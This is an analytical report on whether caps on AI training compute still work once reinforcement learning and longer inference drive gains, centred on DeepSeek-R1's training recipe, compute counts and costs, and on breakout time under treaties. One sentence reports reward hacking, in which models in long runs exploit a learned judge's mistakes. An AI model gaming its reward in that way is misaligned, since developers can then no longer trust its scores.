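# Reinforcement learning and inference compute as ways around caps on AI training

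## How reasoning models are built and what a training cap counts

A training cap limits the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train an AI model. These are counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication on a computer chip. Laws in the European Union and California already attach duties to models trained with more than a certain number of FLOP, and at least one draft international agreement would forbid training above a much lower number. The case for such rules goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which found that language models predicted text better, along a smooth curve, as developers used more operations to train them. The number of operations was therefore a usable stand-in for a model's ability, and officials could estimate it before the model existed.

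Since late 2024, much of the progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that score well, and from letting finished models compute for longer before answering. Whether a cap on training operations still limits capability depends on where developers use computing operations and which of those operations the cap counts.

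### From pretraining to use

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer combines with an input text to predict what comes next. The computer processes text as tokens, which are pieces about the length of a short word. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts the parameters after each batch so that the model predicts the next token a little better. The result is a base model, which can write fluently and reproduce many facts but does not yet follow instructions well.

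All later training is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model practices prediction on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning comes next. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao et al., 2026) describes it as a loop of generating, evaluating and updating. The developer draws a batch of tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers, and the model makes several attempts, called rollouts, at each one. A checker scores the rollouts, the training software adjusts the parameters to make the better ones more likely, and the updated model attempts the next batch.

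One common version of the method defines "better" as the score of a rollout minus the average score for the same problem, divided by the standard deviation of those scores. If every attempt at a problem succeeds, or every attempt fails, the differences are all zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, although the developer has paid for all the attempts. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that developers of language models invariably begin reinforcement learning from a pretrained model. A model with random parameters would almost never produce a correct proof or a working program, so there would be almost nothing to reward.

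Inference is running a trained model without changing it, and inference compute is the operations this takes. A reasoning model has learned, largely through reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1 brought the approach to public attention in late 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 showed in January 2025 that it could be cheap. A longer chain of thought uses more inference compute and, within limits, gives better answers.

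Until recently, post-training used a tiny share of training compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that DeepSeek-V3, the base for R1, took 2,664,000 chip-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training, which is less than 0.2 per cent of the total. That figure slightly understates post-training, since V3 learned part of its reasoning from an R1-series model whose own training is not counted. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and policy staff at Google DeepMind wrote in a joint piece that pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of all training compute when the EU was drafting its AI Act. They also wrote that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. Growth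 that fast cannot last long, because it would take reinforcement learning from a tenth of pretraining compute to parity within half a year.

### Counting the operations

Two rules of thumb do most of the work in this field, and both appear in the paper by Kaplan and colleagues. To process one token, a chip multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP for one token. Training needs a second pass, backwards through the model, to find out how each parameter should change. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one because, as a derivation in *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, spells out, the chip has to compute gradients with respect to the weights and again with respect to the inputs. Two plus four makes six:

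- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens generated

One adjustment matters for most current models. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, and only 37 billion parameters are active for any one token. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, recommend counting the active parameters only, because the others do no arithmetic. DeepSeek pretrained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

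6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give an answer eighteen times higher, so a careless reading of a rule could change a model's calculated training compute by more than a factor of ten.

The number of operations can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the time they ran and the fraction of peak speed they achieved. DeepSeek's 2,664,000 chip-hours are about 9.6 billion chip-seconds, so to perform 3.3 × 10^24 operations, each chip must have averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 per second. That is a third of the roughly 10^15 that Erben and colleagues give as the peak of Nvidia's H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and within the 20 to 60 per cent they regard as normal. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. It did much of the arithmetic in a faster 8-bit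 format, so the true utilisation was lower, but the two methods agree about as well as they usually do. Across 23 models for which both estimates exist, the average gap was a factor of 1.4, which is tolerable for rules that work in powers of ten.

Generating text takes little compute by comparison. DeepSeek-V3 uses 2 × 37 billion, or 7.4 × 10^10, FLOP to generate one token, and 7.4 × 10^14 FLOP to generate a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens. Its inference compute would match its pretraining compute after about 44 trillion tokens, or 4.4 billion such chains. No single user generates close to that many, but a service with hundreds of millions of users could.

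The 2N rule gives only a minimum for the compute a reasoning model uses, because it leaves out the work of relating each token to all the tokens before it, which grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore that term because they mostly trained on texts of 1,024 tokens. By their criterion, it is small only while the text is much shorter than twelve times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model). Chains of thought that run to tens of thousands of tokens may be too long to meet that condition.

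### A rollout is inference inside a training run

Reinforcement learning combines the two kinds of arithmetic. Shen and colleagues count 2N operations to generate each rollout token and 6N to update the model on it. If the developer also compares the model with a frozen earlier copy, the copy adds another 2N. The total is 8N to 10N, and generation makes up a fifth to a quarter of it.

Generating rollouts takes up a larger share of a reinforcement-learning run's time than of its operations. Gholipour and colleagues timed each step of a run and found that generation took 49 per cent of the time on an ordinary workload and 58 per cent when the chains of thought were long. Earlier measurements they cite range from about 70 to over 90 per cent. Generation is slow because a model has to write its tokens one after another, and in the simplest set-up the whole system waits for the slowest rollout,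 whereas the update can process all the tokens of a finished rollout at once. An inspector would therefore classify such a run as mostly updating if they counted operations, but as mostly inference if they timed the chips.

Rollouts also run on the same software engines that serve customers. The two look nearly the same at the level of the chip, because in both cases a model reads a prompt and writes text. Only what the developer does with the text afterwards makes it training. Suppose a developer has a model write a hundred solutions to each of a million problems, keeps the ten best for each, and fine-tunes the model on them a week later. The fine-tuning is training by any definition, but a rule has to specify whether generating the hundred million solutions is part of the training run.

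Existing guidance differs on which operations count. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer has to count the operations behind all hundred samples, including the ninety it threw away, unless the data are publicly accessible. The developer may leave out the training of a reward model (a separate model that scores rollouts) and of a larger "teacher" from which the model learned. Erben and colleagues had recommended a narrower test that counts only computation that updates the final model's parameters or produces training material tied to that model's current state. It would exclude the computation behind generated text that another developer could reuse equally well.

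These choices can outweigh everything else in the count. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing one move in self-play took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 10^11. A rule that counted only the updates would have missed more than 99 per cent of the computation that made the program strong. The imbalance is smaller for language models, but it grows when a developer generates many rollouts and updates on few of them. Erben and colleagues describe the boundary between training and deployment as "rapidly dissolving".

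### What a rule can limit

People who speak of "compute caps" may have any of four limits in mind, and reinforcement learning and longer thinking fare differently under each.

| What the rule limits | Reinforcement learning | Longer thinking in use |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining FLOP | Free | Free |
| All training FLOP | Counts, once the rule defines which rollouts belong to training | Free |
| Number of chips | Competes for a fixed capacity | Competes for the same capacity |
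| Use of chips | Depends on the permitted workloads | Depends on the permitted workloads |

A limit on pretraining FLOP is the easiest to apply, because the total can be calculated before the run begins from the parameter count and the number of training tokens. It is also the easiest to evade. A limit on all training FLOP would cover reinforcement learning too, but it raises the problem of how to count rollouts, and it still doesn't limit how much compute the finished model may use to answer a question.

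Limits on the number of chips do not depend on any of these definitions, because they restrict the total number of operations per month whatever the purpose. Training for longer can make up for part of the shortfall. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a model agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. According to its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, sixteen H100 chips would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. A rule on the use of chips could let a data centre serve an approved model but forbid it to train a new one. Enforcing that rule would require telling the two activities apart from outside, which rollouts make harder.

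A cap also differs from a reporting threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer takes on legal duties but may still train the model. The EU's 10^25 FLOP and California's 10^26 are reporting thresholds. A company that crosses the EU threshold must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and manage its risks, but it can still sell the model. MIRI's draft sets a cap by prohibiting training above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23. It also requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used about three times the compute that this cap allows, but only about a third of the EU threshold.

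Loopholes matter more for a cap than for a reporting threshold. A threshold selects models for closer attention, and the regulator has other ways to deal with a dangerous model that falls below it. The European Commission, for example, can designate a model as posing systemic risk whatever its FLOP count. A cap on its own has no such fallback. If a developer can stay under it and still reach the capability it is meant to prevent, the cap has failed. A loophole that is a minor problem for the European or Californian law may therefore defeat the purpose of a treaty.

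### Breakout time

A treaty also raises the problem of what happens when a party stops complying. Participants in the AI debate discuss this using the term "breakout time", which comes from nuclear diplomacy and originally meant the time a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one nuclear bomb. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program*, analysts often set "enough" at 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a figure from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

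The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is the best-known agreement to use breakout time as its measure. According to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), American negotiators were told to extend Iran's breakout time to at least one year and hold it there for a decade or more. They did this by limiting Iran to 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent, and 5,060 centrifuges of the oldest design. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA* estimates that breakout time had been two to three months under the interim arrangement before the deal. These estimates cover only the time needed to produce the material for a weapon, not to build one. The year mattered because it gave other governments time to notice and respond.

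In the AI setting, breakout time is how long a party that abandons or cheats on an agreement would need to reach a prohibited capability. AI chips play the role of enriched uranium because they are physical objects that large projects need, only a few specialised factories can make them, and inspectors can count them. A chip count can also be converted into time, because the length of a training run equals the number of operations the prohibited model requires divided by the number of chips times the speed each one achieves.

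The comparison is imperfect because the critical quantity of uranium is fixed by physics, whereas the number of training operations needed for a given capability falls as methods improve. If reinforcement learning or longer thinking provides part of the capability, an estimate based on the size of a pretraining run may be far off.

### The two questions

Do caps on training operations miss the gains from reinforcement learning and inference compute? How do those gains affect estimates of breakout time based on counts of training chips?

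The first question has drawn three answers. One is that caps are obsolete, because a developer can now make large gains with operations that the cap doesn't count or that add little to the counted total. People who hold this view are impressed by cases like one from Epoch AI and its co-authors. OpenAI's o1 scored 77 per cent on a test of graduate-level science questions, while GPT-4o, probably its base model, scored 48 per cent. o1's reasoning training likely used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining.

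The opposite answer is that caps still constrain developers, because reinforcement learning works well only on a strong base model, which takes a great deal of pretraining, and thinking for longer only strengthens abilities the model already has. A cap that limits the base model would therefore also limit what a developer can build on it.

The remaining answer is that compute is still worth limiting, but caps need to be redesigned. A rule has to count different operations, set separate limits for separate stages, or cover chips and how they are used instead of operations.

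## What DeepSeek-R1 did and what its reinforcement learning cost

DeepSeek-R1 is a well-documented case of a developer turning an existing base model into a strong reasoning model for very little money. DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, o1 scored higher on six of the eleven benchmarks where DeepSeek reported results for both models. DeepSeek described the training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and disclosed its cost eight months later, in the supplement to the peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

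### R1-Zero, step by step

DeepSeek trained two models from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base. R1-Zero was an experiment in using reinforcement learning alone, and R1 is the more usable model that came out of it.

For R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes before reinforcement learning. Its researchers suspected that human solutions would hold the model back, partly because people tend to leave out the checking and backtracking when they write up a solution.

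The training questions all had answers that a program could check. DeepSeek lists 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. It left out mathematical proofs because a program cannot easily tell whether a proof is right. An answer to a mathematics question earned a reward of 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, the software ran the model's code against test cases. A separate, equally weighted reward went to answers that put the reasoning and the final answer in their proper places. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network to judge the reasoning because, in long training runs, models learn to exploit that network's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking.

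In each round of training, the model wrote 8,192 answers, 16 to each of 512 questions. The software scored the answers, split them at random into 16 batches of 512, and updated the parameters once for each batch. DeepSeek made 10,400 updates in all, or 650 rounds.

### The group-relative update

The rule for adjusting the parameters is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek had introduced in earlier work. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model in training.) For each question the model writes a group of G answers, which earn rewards r_1 to r_G. Each answer's "advantage" is the group-relative score introduced earlier:

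A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

It then adjusts the parameters to raise the average, over all questions and answers, of this quantity:

min( ρ_i × A_i , clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i ) − β × D_i

Here ρ_i is the current model's probability of writing answer i divided by the model's probability of writing it at the start of the round. It begins at 1 and changes as the model is updated during the round. The clip function keeps ρ_i between 1 − ε and 1 + ε so that no single answer can change the model too much. D_i measures how far the current model has moved from a frozen reference copy, and β sets the penalty for moving. D_i equals x − log x − 1, where x is the reference copy's probability of writing the answer divided by the current model's.

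If 4 of the 16 answers to a question are right, the mean reward, leaving out the reward for format, is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. The update makes the four right answers more likely and the twelve wrong ones less likely. A right answer counts for much more when right answers are rare. If only one of the 16 is right, its advantage is 3.87, and each wrong answer has −0.26.

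The two restraints in the formula were weak in practice, which let the model move a long way from V3-Base. If the current model has become twice as likely as the reference copy to write an answer, D_i is 0.19. DeepSeek set β to 0.001, so the penalty is about 0.0002, compared with an advantage of 1.73. DeepSeek also replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 updates. In R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set ε to 10, so clipping would stop rewarding a good answer only once it had become eleven times as likely.

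GRPO also saves compute. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the first, to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. When DeepSeek compared the two on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse at its default setting but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage is therefore that it needs less memory, fewer operations and fewer tuning runs.

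### Scores and answer length

DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a number. The model's average score on a single attempt rose from 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent during training. It scored 86.7 per cent when DeepSeek took the most common answer from several attempts at each problem. The gains were largest on hard problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty, accuracy at the hardest level rose from about 55 to 90 per cent, while the model soon solved 90 to 95 per cent of the easier problems.

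The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the model was not rewarded for length. Epoch AI estimated from charts in the first version of DeepSeek's paper that answers averaged about 4,000 tokens over the run and about 8,000 by its end. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent, as the model went back over its own work more often.

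Some of the improvement therefore comes from inference compute, and the AIME scores reflect the combined effect of training and longer answers. At update 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and scores and answer lengths both jumped. Writing an answer of 8,000 tokens takes at least ten times as many operations as writing one of a few hundred, and users of the finished model need that extra compute for every hard question.

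### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek built R1 in four further stages and tested the model after each one.

| Model | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 (%) | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on V3-Base | 77.9 | 1444 | 24.7 |
| R1-Dev1 | Fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of readable solutions | 59.0 | 1534 | 50.1 |
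| R1-Dev2 | Reinforcement learning, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0 | 1687 | 55.8 |
| R1-Dev3 | Fine-tuned V3-Base on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 1746 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 2029 | 87.6 |

Codeforces is a programming contest site, and AlpacaEval tests how well a model handles everyday requests. The four extra stages more than tripled the AlpacaEval score but added only two points on AIME, so R1-Zero already had most of R1's mathematical ability.

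The readable solutions used to train R1-Dev1 came mostly from R1-Zero. DeepSeek sampled R1-Zero's answers, kept the correct ones, had people rewrite some in a more natural style, and used a language model to rewrite more in the same way. For R1-Dev3, it collected about 600,000 reasoning examples from the previous checkpoint and added about 200,000 examples on other subjects from V3's post-training. The last stage ran for 1,700 updates. DeepSeek used rewards based on human preferences only in the final 400, because in longer runs the preference score kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

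The R1-Dev3 result matters most for a cap. DeepSeek made this model by going back to V3-Base and fine-tuning it on text, with no reinforcement learning on its parameters, yet it slightly outscored R1-Zero on AIME. If the examples averaged 8,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumes, two or three passes through them total 13 to 19 billion tokens, which by the 6N rule takes 3 to 4 × 10^21 FLOP, or about a thousandth of V3's pretraining compute. A developer who already has a good set of reasoning examples can avoid most of the compute needed to produce the skill.

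### Training small models on R1's outputs

DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller open-weight models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. This is a form of distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the output of a stronger "teacher". DeepSeek did no reinforcement learning on the students it released. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the students reason better than the instruction-tuned versions of the same models, which Alibaba and Meta had already post-trained.

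For the 32-billion-parameter student, the same assumptions about length give 2.5 to 3.7 × 10^21 FLOP. The smallest student needed 1 to 2 × 10^20 FLOP. Even a strict limit on post-training compute would allow runs this small, unless it also counted the teacher's training or restricted access to the teacher's outputs.

Epoch AI suggests that this is why OpenAI and other companies might want to keep their models' chains of thought secret. DeepSeek, by contrast, published its models, so anyone can download R1 and generate as many examples as their chips allow. The small models distilled from R1 still did not match it.

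### The bill

According to the *Nature* supplement, R1's post-training took 147,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 of these, training R1 itself took 41,000, and creating the fine-tuning examples took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total cost is $294,000.

These figures agree with the other details DeepSeek gives. It trained R1-Zero on 512 chips for about 198 hours, or a little over 101,000 chip-hours, and then trained R1 on the same chips for roughly 80 hours. All of the training that turned V3-Base into R1 would therefore fit into twelve days on 512 chips.

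Training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, and R1's post-training added about 5 per cent to that. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the same figure.

### From chip-hours to operations

Converting these chip-hours into operations requires an assumption about what fraction of their peak speed the chips reached. At the H800's peak of roughly 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, 147,000 hours would give about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 20 to 40 per cent of peak, a normal rate for pretraining, the total would be 1 to 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

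Reinforcement learning tends to use chips less efficiently than that, because so much of the time goes on generating text. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes utilisation of 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning and 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining. The reinforcement learning range would put R1's post-training between about 3 × 10^22 and 10^23 operations.

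DeepSeek's published settings allow a more direct estimate of R1-Zero's training compute, which is lower still. The run took 10,400 steps and produced 512 answers at each, or 5.3 million in total. At an average of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, that is 21 to 43 billion tokens. The model has 37 billion active parameters, and generating and learning from each token takes 8 to 10 operations per parameter, so the total is between 0.6 and 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. At peak speed, R1-Zero's 101,000 chip-hours could have supplied 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, so on this count the chips ran at 2 to 4 per cent of their peak.

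The time needed to write the longest answers makes that low figure plausible. Each of the 650 rounds lasted about 18 minutes on average. DeepSeek was serving R1 to customers at about 50 tokens a second, and at that speed an answer of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes and one of 65,536 takes 22. If at least one of the 8,192 answers in each round ran to the length limit, and the whole cluster waited for it, the waiting alone would take up about 143 of the 198 hours, and most of the chips would have been idle for much of that time.

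The count is uncertain because it uses an average answer length read from a chart of the original run, and the late answers may have been a good deal longer. DeepSeek's published question counts also don't match. It describes the run as 1.6 passes through its questions, which implies about 208,000 questions, but it lists fewer than 90,000 reasoning questions. Even so, the settings are better evidence than a utilisation rate borrowed from pretraining. If the later stages ran at a similar rate, all of R1's post-training took around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and a true figure above 10^23 would be surprising.

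How one measures compute matters for any rule that sets a numerical limit. R1's post-training equals 5 per cent of V3's total in chip-hours but less than 1 per cent in operations. Estimating the operations from chip-hours at 20 to 40 per cent utilisation would put it at or above the 10^23 limit on post-training in MIRI's draft agreement, while the direct count puts it at about a fifth of that limit.

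In early 2025, before DeepSeek published these settings, Epoch AI estimated that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP. It multiplied 8,000 updates by 1,024 questions per update, 64 answers per question, 4,000 tokens per answer, 37 billion parameters, and 8 operations per parameter per token. Epoch AI took the numbers of questions and answers from DeepSeek's earlier work and named them as its biggest source of uncertainty. DeepSeek had used 32 questions per update and 16 answers per question, which is 1/128 as many answers per update as Epoch AI had assumed.

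Epoch AI's count of operations was therefore probably 40 to 100 times too high, but its price of about $1 million was only three or four times too high. Epoch AI had assumed that the chips ran about as efficiently as in pretraining, which offset much of the effect of the miscount on the price. It had also dismissed a utilisation of around 5 per cent as unrealistic. In the later piece, Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at a fifth of V3's pretraining compute, which matches the old estimate. DeepSeek's figures imply that the reinforcement learning took about 4 per cent of the chip-hours used in V3's pretraining, and perhaps 0.3 per cent of the operations.

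### What the price leaves out

The largest omission from the $294,000 figure is the base model, V3, which cost about $6 million more, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek credits the base model with much of the result. V3's pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including many worked chains of reasoning, as well as web pages with answers that OpenAI's models had written. V3-Base could therefore already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning made the good ones more frequent.

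The price also leaves out the cost of experiments, staff, and the people who wrote and checked training examples. DeepSeek first tried its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older A100 chips, and the 147,000 hours do not include that work. *DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, compares V3's $6 million to a single line in a product's bill of materials. The firm is confident that DeepSeek has spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history, and notes that one of the main innovations in V3's design took a team several months to develop.

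Epoch AI found that two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, also spent less than half of their research and development computing budgets on final training runs. It compared the companies' spending with the compute used to train the models they released.

These omissions make $294,000 a misleading figure for a developer starting from nothing, who would have to spend many millions of dollars to build a model like R1. A developer who follows can download the base model, read the recipe, and avoid most of the failed experiments, so their real cost is close to a few hundred thousand dollars. If a cap took effect today, many developers would already be in that position, because nobody can recall the published weights.

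### Budgets since R1

Reinforcement learning has become more expensive since then. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, published in December 2025, DeepSeek reported that post-training had cost more than 10 per cent as much as pretraining. The share was less than 0.2 per cent for V3, a year earlier, and about 5 per cent for R1. If DeepSeek was comparing chip-hours and took V3's pretraining as its base, the new figure means at least 266,000 hours, or $530,000 at the same rental price, which is nearly twice R1's bill. DeepSeek also argued that open-weight models were falling behind closed ones partly because their developers spent too little on post-training.

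DeepSeek spent the money on a wider range of skills. R1 had improved little on software engineering, and *DeepSeek-R1* explains that tests of this work take so long to run that DeepSeek had not applied large-scale reinforcement learning to it. For V3.2, DeepSeek built more than 1,800 simulated environments and 85,000 tasks in which a model has to use tools such as a search engine or a code editor. It also used large-scale reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist model for each of six fields, including mathematics, programming and web search. The specialist models then generated training data for the final model, which went through thousands more updates.

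DeepSeek went further with *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), training more than ten specialists, again with fine-tuning and GRPO, and merging them by distillation. The final model writes its own answers, and training moves its next-token probabilities closer to those of the relevant specialist. This replaced the last stage of reinforcement learning used for V3.2. A rule that counted only updates to the final model would miss all the reinforcement learning used to train the specialists.

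DeepSeek's description of this pipeline gives no figure for the compute it used, so the size of V4's reinforcement learning has to be inferred. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so by the 6N rule its pretraining took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's reporting threshold of 10^25. If DeepSeek again used a tenth as much compute for post-training, that stage took about 10^24 FLOP, some fifty times R1's, and adding it would put the model over the threshold. The 6N rule is too rough to establish which side of the threshold V4-Pro falls on, but post-training is now large enough to push a model this close to the threshold over it.

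Developers elsewhere have also moved to larger runs. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reinforcement-learning stage of Olmo 3.1 Think, an open 32-billion-parameter model from November 2025, took four weeks on 200 chips. That is about 134,000 chip-hours, nearly as many as all of R1's post-training, for a model with slightly fewer active parameters. By 2026 a single experiment on scaling up reinforcement learning could take between 10,000 and 100,000 chip-hours, so one test could use about as many as DeepSeek had used on R1-Zero. The trend may well continue, since Shen and colleagues found in small-scale experiments that the best share for reinforcement learning grows with the total budget.

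Small runs are still possible. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 763 chip-hours for the reinforcement learning behind the released version of an Indian model, out of about 53,000 for the whole project. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $1,500. The 763 hours exclude tests and discarded runs, and the released model went through only 40 steps of reinforcement learning, so the run was closer to a final adjustment than to what DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. Supervised fine-tuning took more than twenty times as many hours.

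Repeating R1's training on a published base model is therefore still cheap, and fine-tuning on an existing model's reasoning costs even less. Post-training for DeepSeek's best models, however, is no longer cheap. It still appears to cost less than their pretraining, but it would no longer be negligible under a rule that counted it properly.

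## Two opposed views of whether training caps still work

Both sides of this debate accept that compute matters, but they disagree about how much capability a developer can gain from computation that a training cap doesn't count. Much of the case against caps comes from Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, who set it out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), three weeks after the release of R1. His *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), written that October for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, restates it more cautiously. In both, Ord argues that a developer can get around a cap by using extra inference compute either at deployment, when the finished model answers questions, or during training, when the model's best outputs are used to train its successor.

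### Longer thinking after deployment

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, and then runs it with 10,000 times the usual inference compute. Ord assumes that each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about 0.7 orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. The 10,000-fold increase would then be worth about 2.8 orders of magnitude, and the model would perform roughly like one trained on 10^27 FLOP.

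Ord expects the early trouble to come from people who multiply inference by a very large factor, perhaps 100,000, for a few important tasks. If an ordinary answer takes 1,000 tokens, the enlarged one takes 100 million, which the model could spread over many separate attempts. By the 2N rule, this would take 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP on DeepSeek-V3, only about 1/450,000 of the model's pretraining compute. Sixteen H100 chips running at a tenth of their peak speed would finish in about 77 minutes. Someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon may need good answers to only a few questions, and Ord thinks inference scaling increases the number of models that could supply them.

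Extra inference compute helps only if the model can use it. Ord concedes that current techniques often reach a plateau, where more inference adds nothing. Getting past a plateau takes a lot of research, but he thinks this research is moving quickly. His example is OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini on the ARC-AGI benchmark without visibly reaching a plateau. However, o3 and o1-mini are different models, so the comparison does not show a single model improving across the whole range.

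A government could try to count inference compute too. Ord objects that such a limit would depend on what each user did with a model, whereas a training limit identifies dangerous models before anyone uses them. Inference is also easier than training to spread across many sites, so officials would learn less about where the most capable AI is running by monitoring the largest data centres.

### Inference inside the laboratory

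A developer can also spend the extra compute before releasing a model. In the simplest version, a reasoning model writes many proofs and programs, software checks them, and the developer adds the ones that pass to the pretraining data for a new base model. Ord doesn't find this very interesting for governance, because it mainly lets developers keep scaling up pretraining, which would count toward a cap.

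He worries more about a loop called iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification means giving a model more inference compute so that it produces better answers. Distillation means training a model to give those better answers without the extra compute. The developer then repeats both steps with the improved model.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go in this way. DeepMind began with a network, M0, whose parameters were random. For any board position, M0 produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The loop then ran as follows:

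1. Two copies of M0 played 25,000 games against each other. Before each move, a search program looked ahead through possible moves and replies, and called M0 thousands of times to decide which ones to explore. M0 with search played better than M0 alone, but each move cost far more.
2. DeepMind trained M0 further, to predict the moves that the search favoured and the results of the games. This produced M1, which played better than M0 when neither used search.
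3. Two copies of M1, now with search, played the next set of games at a higher level than before, and DeepMind used those games to train M2.

After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it was beating that version by 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, which implies about 1,160 rounds of the training loop. By then its Elo rating with search was 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and a little over 3,000 for the best human players. Without search it was rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Training on the search's output had made the network much stronger, but search during play still added more than 2,000 points, so much of the program's strength still depended on inference compute.

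For language models, Ord imagines starting with a model such as GPT-4o, amplifying it into a reasoning model like o1, and training a new model to give the same final answers without the chain of thought. DeepSeek completed roughly one round of this process when it fine-tuned V3-Base on R1-Zero's answers, but the new model still wrote out the long reasoning, so users had to pay for that inference.

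The loop may not work for language models. It could level off after a few rounds, need a larger model each time, or take years of engineering. Ord also allows that it might work only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where the training signal is reliable, as it is in Go because every game has an undisputed winner. In October 2025 he added that nobody had yet seen a laboratory succeed with the method on language models, which he considered a reason for doubt.

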